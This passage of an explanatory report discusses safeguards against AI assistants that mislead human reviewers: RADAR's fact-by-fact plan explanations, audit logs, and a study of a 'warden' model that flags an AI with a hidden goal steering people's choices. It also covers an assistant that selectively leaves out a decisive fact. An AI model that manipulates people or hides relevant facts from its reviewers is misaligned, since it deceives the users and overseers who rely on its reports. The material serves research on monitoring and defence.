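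Reviewers can also examine a correction one part at a time. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a program that helps a fire commander make plans. The commander can accept or reject each fact in RADAR's explanation of a plan. In their example, the explanation includes a requirement to alert the fire chief before sending either rescuers or large fire engines. The commander accepts this for the rescuers but not the engines, and RADAR makes a new plan. This protects people who know better than the assistant, but they can't reject a fact that the explanation leaves out.

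If a log records every document the assistant opened and everything it told the reviewer, an auditor can see that it read about the 24-hour limit and didn't mention it. A record of what the assistant inferred about the reviewer would also help, because leaving out E is more suspicious if the assistant had noted that the reviewer didn't know it. But logs usually help only after the verdict, and the auditor still has to realise that the missing fact matters. The assistant's own account of its reasons may also be incomplete, so a record of the files it opened is more reliable.

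### Warnings from a third party

Wachowiak and colleagues tested a safeguard that works during the conversation. A second AI model, which they call a warden, reads what the person and the first AI write to each other and can send the person private advice. The warden can't see the first AI's private reasoning or block its messages.

In the experiment with 120 people, half of each person's conversations were with an AI that had a hidden goal. Without a warden, people made the choice it was steering them toward 65.4% of the time, including those who would have made that choice anyway. With a warden, this fell to 30.4%. The warden was a weaker model than the AI it watched. This is encouraging for oversight, because reviewers may need protection from an AI more capable than any they fully trust.

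Simulations in which language models played the people gave similar results. The AI with the hidden goal succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. Wardens no more capable than the simulated people they protected reduced its success to 13.5%, and wardens as capable as the AI they watched reduced it to 10.8%. Telling the simulated people to be sceptical worked better than some wardens, but not as well as the best ones.

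The main drawback is false alarms. When the first AI was honest, people with a warden made the choice it was helping them toward 8.6 percentage points less often, and in simulations the drop was 14.8 points. In an investment task, the warden sometimes treated honest advice to seek the best average return as manipulation. Some of these changes were harmless. For example, when an honest coding assistant asked for access to a folder, people with a warden often offered to share only the files it needed.

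These figures give a rough idea of when a warden is worth using. It prevented 35.0 bad choices in every 100 conversations with a manipulative AI and cost 8.6 good ones in every 100 with an honest AI. If all mistakes are equally serious, the benefits exceed the costs only when the share of manipulative conversations is greater than:

8.6 ÷ (35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 20%

If a mistake caused by manipulation is ten times as serious as one caused by a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 2%. A company that reviews payment code might reasonably accept that trade-off, but one that reviews advertising slogans might not.

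The experiment doesn't show whether a warden would detect selective correction. The warden had the least effect in the hiring task, where the 19-point fall was not statistically significant, and it also misclassified honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. That task may be the closest of the four to selective correction, because an adviser can favour a candidate just by choosing which true facts to emphasise.

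A warden has no reason to object to an assistant's accurate explanation of the identifier unless it has information about the 24-hour limit. The company could give the warden the payment service's documentation and a log of what the assistant has read, and ask it to look for missing facts that would change the verdict. Wachowiak and colleagues did not test this kind of warden.
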